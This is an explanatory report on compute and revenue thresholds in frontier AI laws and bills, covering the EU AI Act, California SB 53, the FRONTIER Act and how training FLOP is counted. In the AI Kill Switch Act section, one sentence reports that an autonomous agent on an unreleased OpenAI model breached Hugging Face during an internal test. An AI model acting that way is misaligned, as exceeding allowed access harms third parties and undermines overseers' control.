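# Objective thresholds and fallback rules in frontier AI regulation

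## What is a legal threshold for frontier AI, and what is a fallback rule?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Several governments have written laws or orders that put extra duties on the developers of such models, such as notifying a regulator, testing for dangerous abilities, or protecting the model against theft. Each law needs a test to determine which models it covers, and the usual test is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and places whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. A fallback rule decides whether the law applies when nobody can make that comparison because the evidence is missing, unusable or in dispute.

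Most thresholds for frontier AI are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set it at 10^26.

### Why the law needs a boundary

"Frontier model" has no self-evident meaning, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how a law that left the phrase undefined would harm both companies and the public. A company that could not tell whether the law covered its model might overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and be penalized. The public would get less protection, more expensive enforcement and more lawsuits about the law's scope.

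A threshold also keeps the burden in proportion to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites two of the many precedents in US law. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties, and the Dodd-Frank Act subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision.

The developer needs to know the boundary earliest, while it is still planning a training run. If it learns only after release that the law covers its model, it can no longer change how it handled the training data. A test based on computation can realistically give early warning. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission reasons in its guidelines that developers allocate computing resources when they plan a large run, and so can forecast whether they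 will cross the line. A regulator needs the boundary to know whom to ask for reports and where to send its few technical staff. Courts use it last, sometimes years after the event, when they must decide from evidence whether the law applied at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that even where no statute sets a threshold, a court could treat the amount of computation as one sign that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

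### What training compute measures

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts those numbers step by step, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part.

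This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's performance would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate a developer would need about 53,000 chips for a week, or 4,400 for twelve weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real chips run below their top speed, so a developer would need more of them in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a chip rental price that they call optimistic.

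Training compute leaves out inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers a user. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can use more computation answering them than it used in training. None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews covers inference.

### From compute to capability to risk

A count of operations is only indirectly related to the harm lawmakers want to prevent. Heim and Koessler describe the connection as a chain of correlations. More training compute correlates with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability (success at concrete tasks), and greater capability with greater risk. People can put a more capable model to more dangerous uses, and they will also rely on it more heavily, so its failures can do more harm.

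The link between compute and loss is the most firmly established. Researchers have measured it repeatedly and describe it with formulas called scaling laws. But it holds for a given training method, and methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes an estimate that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months. Heim and Koessler do not regard such improvements as a way around a threshold. A developer that cuts its compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model.

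The relationship between loss and capability is less smooth. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Others answer that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, because what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is whether it crashes. Under either account, a compute figure gives legislators little indication of which particular abilities a model will have.

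The link between capability and risk is even weaker. How much harm a capable model does depends on factors outside the model: whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target.

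In 2024 Heim and Koessler called training compute a "very crude" proxy but the best available for a first pass, and they expected any weakening to be gradual. The weakening has since become easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that two other uses of compute have become more important relative to pre-training, the large initial phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. These are reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and test-time compute, the extra computation used to improve a model's answer to a question. A law that counts all training compute includes reinforcement learning but misses test-time compute, and a law that counts only pre-training misses both. *Beyond Training* still retains compute thresholds as a pre-screen at the training stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using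 training compute alone and says that such thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as a cheap initial filter. There is thus a fair amount of agreement that regulators can use training compute to help choose which models to examine, but much less support for letting it determine what safety measures a developer must take.

### Objective and evaluative criteria

A count of operations is an objective criterion because two competent people with the same data would reach the same answer. An evaluative criterion requires judgment. The revoked US order used both kinds. Its general definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", a phrase reasonable experts could interpret differently. For reporting duties, it set a count of operations that would apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

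An objective threshold can still be inaccurate. A developer's number of employees is an objective fact, yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against customary measures of company size. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and the report cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. A headcount threshold could miss such companies, resulting in under-inclusion, where the law fails to cover models that pose much risk. It could also cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Covering models that pose little risk is called over-inclusion.

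Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few, and that the choice is hard because the risk at each level of compute is very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues add that people differ in which error they would rather tolerate. They also note that adjusting a general measure will not capture every dangerous system, because one trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on tests of general ability.

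Numerical thresholds also differ in legal weight. A number may settle the question outright, or it may create a presumption, a fact that the law takes as true, in some cases only until someone proves otherwise. It may also be only a guide. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for instance, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to identify whether a model counts as general-purpose but does not decide the matter by itself.

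Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, is set before anyone acts. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is settled afterwards, when a court or agency judges what someone did. Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody must work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, both for people trying to predict what the law requires and for the adjudicator who must decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn how it applies to their plans. A rule is written once, while a standard must be interpreted in each case, so rules look most attractive when the same question comes up often. The case for a rule in frontier AI is mixed, because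 few companies train such models, but each wants an answer before it commits tens of millions of dollars. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes the timing of a law's content from its level of detail. A compute threshold is a rule, and usually a simple one, but it could be more detailed. The US order, for example, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

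### The four parts of a complete definition

A threshold that works in practice needs a metric, a value, a measurement procedure and a fallback rule.

The metric is the quantity that the law measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the candidates into four families, which differ in how early anyone can know the answer:

| What the law measures | Example for AI | When it becomes known |
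|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training |
| The cost of development | Training compute | As an estimate before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

The value is the point on that scale at which duties begin. Drafters tend to give it the most attention, and it is the part people quote in public debate.

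The measurement procedure determines who does the counting, what they include and whether an outsider can check the result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later work to improve the model before release. Heim and Koessler think that companies that rent out computing power could verify a developer's usage without seeing its trade secrets, but this is not yet done in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the three jurisdictions it examines all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of confirming them. An earlier AI policy in New York suggests why independent checks matter. It let each regulated organisation decide for itself whether it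 was in scope, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites it as a warning of "widespread null compliance". When such an organisation publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or has ignored the law.

The fallback rule is the part that drafters most easily forget. Heim and Koessler list five questions for policymakers, about the risks, the models, the metric, the threshold value and the resulting requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* highlights three practical considerations: when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Neither list covers the case where no usable figure exists.

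### How a missing fallback rule lets a developer escape

Consider an invented clause:

> A developer must comply with this Act if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, as calculated by the developer from its own records.

The clause has a metric, a value and something like a measurement procedure. Suppose a company trains a very large model and keeps no record of the operations. When the regulator asks for the figure, the company truthfully answers that it has none. Since the duty depends on a calculation that does not exist, the company has a good argument that the Act does not apply to it. It also has an incentive not to calculate the figure, because a result above 10^26 would bring it under the Act and a lower one would not change its position.

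Deleting the words after the comma helps somewhat, because the regulator can then make its own estimate, but that estimate may not settle whether the Act applies. Suppose the regulator learns from a data centre that the company ran 150,000 A100 chips for ten weeks. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.8 × 10^26 operations. If they averaged 40 percent of full speed, the total was 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies. If they averaged 30 percent, the total was 0.85 × 10^26 and it does not. The regulator cannot tell which figure is right, because only the company could have known and it kept no records.

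The outcome then turns on the burden of proof, the legal rule that determines which side must establish a fact and so which side loses when the evidence runs out. If the regulator bears the burden, the company goes free. A fourth part would reverse the result:

> If the developer cannot produce a reliable figure, the model counts as exceeding 10^26 FLOP unless the developer proves otherwise.

This is a rebuttable presumption, one of several possible forms of fallback rule. On the same facts, the company is now worse off for not measuring. But read literally, the added sentence would also apply to a university group that lost the logs of a small experiment, unless the group could show by other means that it never had enough chips to approach the threshold.

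A leading developer could not easily claim ignorance of its training compute. Heim and Koessler observe that companies plan their training runs carefully and have strong financial reasons to estimate the compute beforehand. A company that modifies someone else's model could more believably claim ignorance if it has never seen the original developer's records. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI (GPAI) cover this case, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Under the guidelines' indicative test, such a company takes on a provider's duties when its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines provide substitute thresholds.

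## Which thresholds do current laws and bills use?

Nearly all the EU and US laws and bills on frontier models use training compute as their main test, with a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Many also use the developer's revenue or spending, mostly to decide how heavy the duties are. A presidential order of June 2026 uses a classified test of hacking ability instead of compute. Almost none of these instruments has a rule for cases where a figure is missing.

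### Where 10^26 came from

The higher value, 10^26, comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, reports that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time and finds no strong technical basis for the figure. The order has since been revoked, but California, New York and Illinois have written the figure into statute, and most of the federal bills use it too.

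Commentators disagree about whether any model has crossed the 10^26 threshold since. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concludes that no existing model meets it. The Center for Data Innovation relies on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, and names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold. It also cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The second account is more credible because it names a model and rests on a systematic count. Even with an objective threshold, outsiders can be unsure which models meet it because developers hold the data.

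### The EU's lower line

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure, and gives it a different legal role. The Center for Data Innovation explains that under Article 51, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The EU's code of practice narrows "systemic risk" to four kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

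The EU AI Act's duties depend on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed figure. Compute is therefore only evidence of capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations falls under the duties unless its developer rebuts the presumption that it has these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold by individual decision.

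### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, describe a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operation total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

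A model trained only on biological sequences is not a foundation model under SB 53, however much computation its training used. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold for such models, but SB 53's definitions do not include one.

SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an increase in the revenue threshold among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The $500 million figure therefore resulted at least partly from bargaining.

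New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar compute threshold, but it also required that the computation cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which reproduces much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. In March 2026 New York's legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

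Dropping the cost floor widened the law. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by about 40 percent before reaching the $100 million floor, and by more if chips became cheaper. Dropping distilled models, by contrast, narrowed the law. California's definitions do not mention distillation, so a distilled model probably falls outside them unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. This matters most when a second company does the distilling, because the original model's developer is already a frontier developer.

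Illinois's SB 315 matches California's definition. The bill was awaiting signature this summer when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a federal draft, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published on 22 October 2026, lists it among three enacted state laws. A developer that knows its status in one of the three states should now know it in the other two.

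Utah nearly became the fourth state with such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, which combined the 10^26 threshold with heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

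### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

The federal government's current definition uses a capability threshold, a level of measured ability, rather than compute. It comes from Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

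The order leaves that determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The law firm commentary *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge, where one might have expected a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The director clearly sets the threshold, but it is slightly ambiguous who decides on a particular model, because the clause describing that decision refers only to "the Federal Government".

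The scheme is voluntary for developers. A company may ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. By its terms, the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that disagreed with a designation could not sue under the order itself.

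A cyber benchmark measures something much closer to the harm than a count of operations does. But it is less predictable for developers, because they cannot run a classified test while planning a training run, and the agencies need only share their assessments "as appropriate". It is also narrower, since it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen.

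### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the federal bill closest to the state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft circulated in June. The draft also used the 10^26 threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that it largely followed the state definitions but added a revenue threshold for frontier developers.

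The bill's text, published as U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes over much of California's wording and then sorts developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months.
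- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that accumulate from one tier to the next. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and must notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers must also retain a licensed outside verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them.

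The text also numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so the definition of "frontier developer" depends on a "subsection (l)" that the section does not contain. The sponsors evidently meant the twelfth definition, "frontier model", and a court would probably read it that way. But this clause determines who is covered, and the error would be easy to fix before a vote.

The bill's prospects changed with the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, released an outline of a revised version, but she had not released the full text by 29 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, whereas the revision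 would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the revision passes, a state could presumably keep a lower compute threshold than the federal one, though that depends on how the final text defines "more protective".

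Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill dating from the summer by the time the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027. The bill would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, funded at $100 million a year. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such body, so the bill may be the Great American AI Act or a successor to it.

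### The Anthropic draft and the argument over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, published an American policy proposal that uses the European threshold of 10^25 operations. It covers developers that train models with more compute than that and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

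In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill. The company told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The next day David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's compute threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

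Sacks has a point if the bill uses only a compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford, and the price is falling. But his objection largely fails if the bill keeps the framework's second condition, which would exempt a start-up that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion a year on research, whatever it trained. 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the financial test as part of the framework but does not say whether the bill includes it. Even with that test, Sacks would be partly right that the law could "eventually" cover start-ups, since successful ones grow and inflation erodes fixed dollar thresholds.

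A bill with a lower compute threshold can still be weaker overall. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the Anthropic draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose compute threshold is ten times higher. Safety advocates also criticized the draft, and on 20 October Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it. The planned changes do not seem to include the compute threshold. In a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered four main criticisms, none of which concerned training compute. On 5 November Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft.

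### Two bills with other designs

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the compute used for training must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill is in committee, and Rep. Ted Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

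Under the second condition, a system released this year would be exempt in its first months on the market because it has no earnings from last year. Those are the months when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. Unreleased systems would be exempt altogether. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

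Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill uses a single test, more than 10^26 operations, with no revenue condition. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

The table compares current laws and bills. A threshold is "necessary" if the law doesn't cover models or developers below it, and "sufficient" if crossing it alone triggers at least some duties.

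| Instrument | Metric and value | Necessary or sufficient? | Who decides | If the figure is unknown | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Sufficient for reporting, until Commerce set its own conditions | Developer, then Commerce | No rule in the interim test | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | Sufficient unless rebutted; not necessary | Developer, then European Commission | Substitute figures for companies that modify others' models; designation possible | In force |
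| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Necessary; sufficient for basic duties if the model is general-purpose | Developer applies the definition | No rule in the definitions | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | As California; until March 2026 also a $100 million cost floor, and distilled models covered | As California | As California | No rule in the shared wording | Enacted and amended |
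| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | No rule in the shared wording | Enacted |
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Necessary and sufficient for designation, which brings no compulsory duties | NSA director | An untested model has no designation | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Over 10^26 operations; revenue threshold | Compute necessary | Largely follows state laws | Published comparisons mention no rule | Draft; led to FRONTIER Act |
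| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Necessary; sufficient for basic duties | Developer; Commerce may raise the values | No rule in the definitions or the section on updating them | In committee; under revision |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Over 10^25 operations; in the framework also $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion yearly R&D | Compute necessary; under the framework, not sufficient | Framework names no official | No rule in the framework's scope provisions | Private draft; under revision |
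| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million compute cost and $500 million earned from the system | Both necessary | Homeland Security writes the rules | Press accounts mention no rule | In committee |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10^26 operations | Necessary and sufficient | Congress must approve any new definition | Press accounts mention no rule | Proposed in 2025 |

### What revenue adds to compute

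A revenue test selects companies that can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure anything about the model. If two companies train identical models and one earns $600 million a year while the other earns $400 million, only the first is a large frontier developer under California law, even though the models are equally dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for a money test that only adjusts the burden, because audits and safety frameworks need staff, and a small developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act keeps the basic duties. The case is weaker where the test is a condition of any coverage, as in Anthropic's framework, because a small company with a dangerous model would then have no duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that tests of company size could be under-inclusive in this way.

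The details of the money test decide more cases than its headline value. Take a new laboratory that has spent $12 billion in two years, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has no product yet:

- In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue.
- Under the FRONTIER Act it also stays in the lowest tier. Its spending would place it in the highest, but each higher tier requires revenue as well.
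- Anthropic's framework covers it, because there high spending can take the place of revenue.
- The AI Kill Switch Act does not reach it, because it sells nothing.

A retailer with $5 billion in annual revenue might spend $150 million in total on training one model of the same size. California would treat it as a large frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier, because it has not spent $1 billion on AI. Anthropic's framework would leave it out if it earns little from AI. Spending is arguably the better guide to who is working at the frontier, and a law that covers developers meeting either a revenue or a spending threshold would also cover the laboratory.

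The two texts also measure revenue over different periods. California uses the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March remains outside the large tier until January. The FRONTIER Act adds up the past 36 months and repeats the test on the first day of each month, so its $50 million threshold averages less than $17 million a year. Both texts count affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

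### Which texts have no rule for a missing figure

SB 53's definitions contain no rule for a developer that cannot state its training compute. New York and Illinois use the same wording, so their laws have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act's definitions have it too, and the section that lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds does not fill it. The EU comes closest to filling it, because the Commission provides substitute thresholds for companies that modify someone else's model and can designate models as posing systemic risk.

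Reporting duties do little to help officials find out which developers are covered, because they apply only to developers that already are. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must register, but a company that denies having trained a frontier model has no reason to. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those materials could help officials estimate how much compute was used in training, but a company could refuse by arguing that nobody has shown it to be covered.

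California's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. This partly addresses the problem of missing training records, because an enforcer could turn to evidence of what the company planned, such as its budget, its chip order, or the forecast it showed investors. The FRONTIER Act keeps the reference to starting a training run but omits the words about intention, which makes it harder to rely on evidence of the company's plans.

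The choice of metric can also make a missing figure less likely. The AI Kill Switch Act's cost test would be much easier to apply to the earlier example of a company that ran 150,000 chips for ten weeks and kept no records. The chips ran for about 252 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at any cloud price above roughly 40 cents per chip-hour. The regulator would need a price list and the numbers of chips and weeks, and the data centre could supply those numbers.

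## How is training compute counted, and what if the figure is unknown?

A developer can calculate training compute in two ways, from the design of the model or from the chips used to train it. Neither gives an exact figure, so a model close to a legal threshold may fall on either side of it. The most detailed official instructions are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

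The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a client update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but both dates are probably mistakes. The update describes the content of the version published on 18 July 2025, and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. The Commission's publication page still offered only the 2025 text on 1 May 2026, and news coverage since then does not seem to mention a new one.

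### What the EU counts

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex then sorts the common cases:

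| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Testing the model, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training the parent model used in distillation |
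| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

The broad count applies only when a developer is checking whether its model presents systemic risk. For other models, training compute means only the computation that directly updates the parameters. One model can therefore have two correct figures, and a developer whose model is near 10^25 needs the larger one.

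Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has produced, can add a lot to the compute total. In the annex's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 operations on training itself. It also uses a model with 200 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and keeps the best 1 trillion. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. If the developer could ignore the discarded text, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

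Publishing the synthetic data would also bring the total below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason is sensible for text a developer finds on the web, but weaker for text the developer generated itself.

The distillation exclusion probably covers less than it seems to. A developer that distils a large model into a small one can leave out the compute used to train the large one. But unless the training data the large model writes is public, the developer must presumably still count the compute used to produce it, since that is synthetic data generation.

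### When the estimate is due

Developers should make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, they must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notice, they give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how they arrived at it.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, similarly proposed that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. It also recommended that regulators clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer may have to notify if it can foresee that crossing is "reasonably likely", which still leaves room for judgment.

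A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring total training compute throughout the model's life. In the European Commission's view, that life includes any further development by the same developer after release. If a company releases a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold while already on the market. The company might argue from the text that the recital refers only to methods used to improve a model "prior to deployment", but that argument is weak in practice because it would let developers release a model early and do much of the training afterwards.

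### The two formulas

The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. For many dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token, the annex gives an approximation:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 reflects how training works. Running the model forward over a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the result is:

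> 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based method works from the chips:

> training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose the developer trained the same model on 10,000 chips for 35 days, or about 3 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to the 989 trillion that the annex uses for Nvidia's H100, and utilisation was 40%:

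> 10,000 × 3,024,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

An advantage of the architecture-based method is that developers know their parameter and token counts almost exactly. But the short formula doesn't fit every model, and many recent ones are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations if all the parameters are counted, well above the EU threshold, but 3 × 10^24 if only the active ones are, well below it. The smaller figure is closer to the actual compute, and it also follows from the annex's more general instruction to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in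 each pass.

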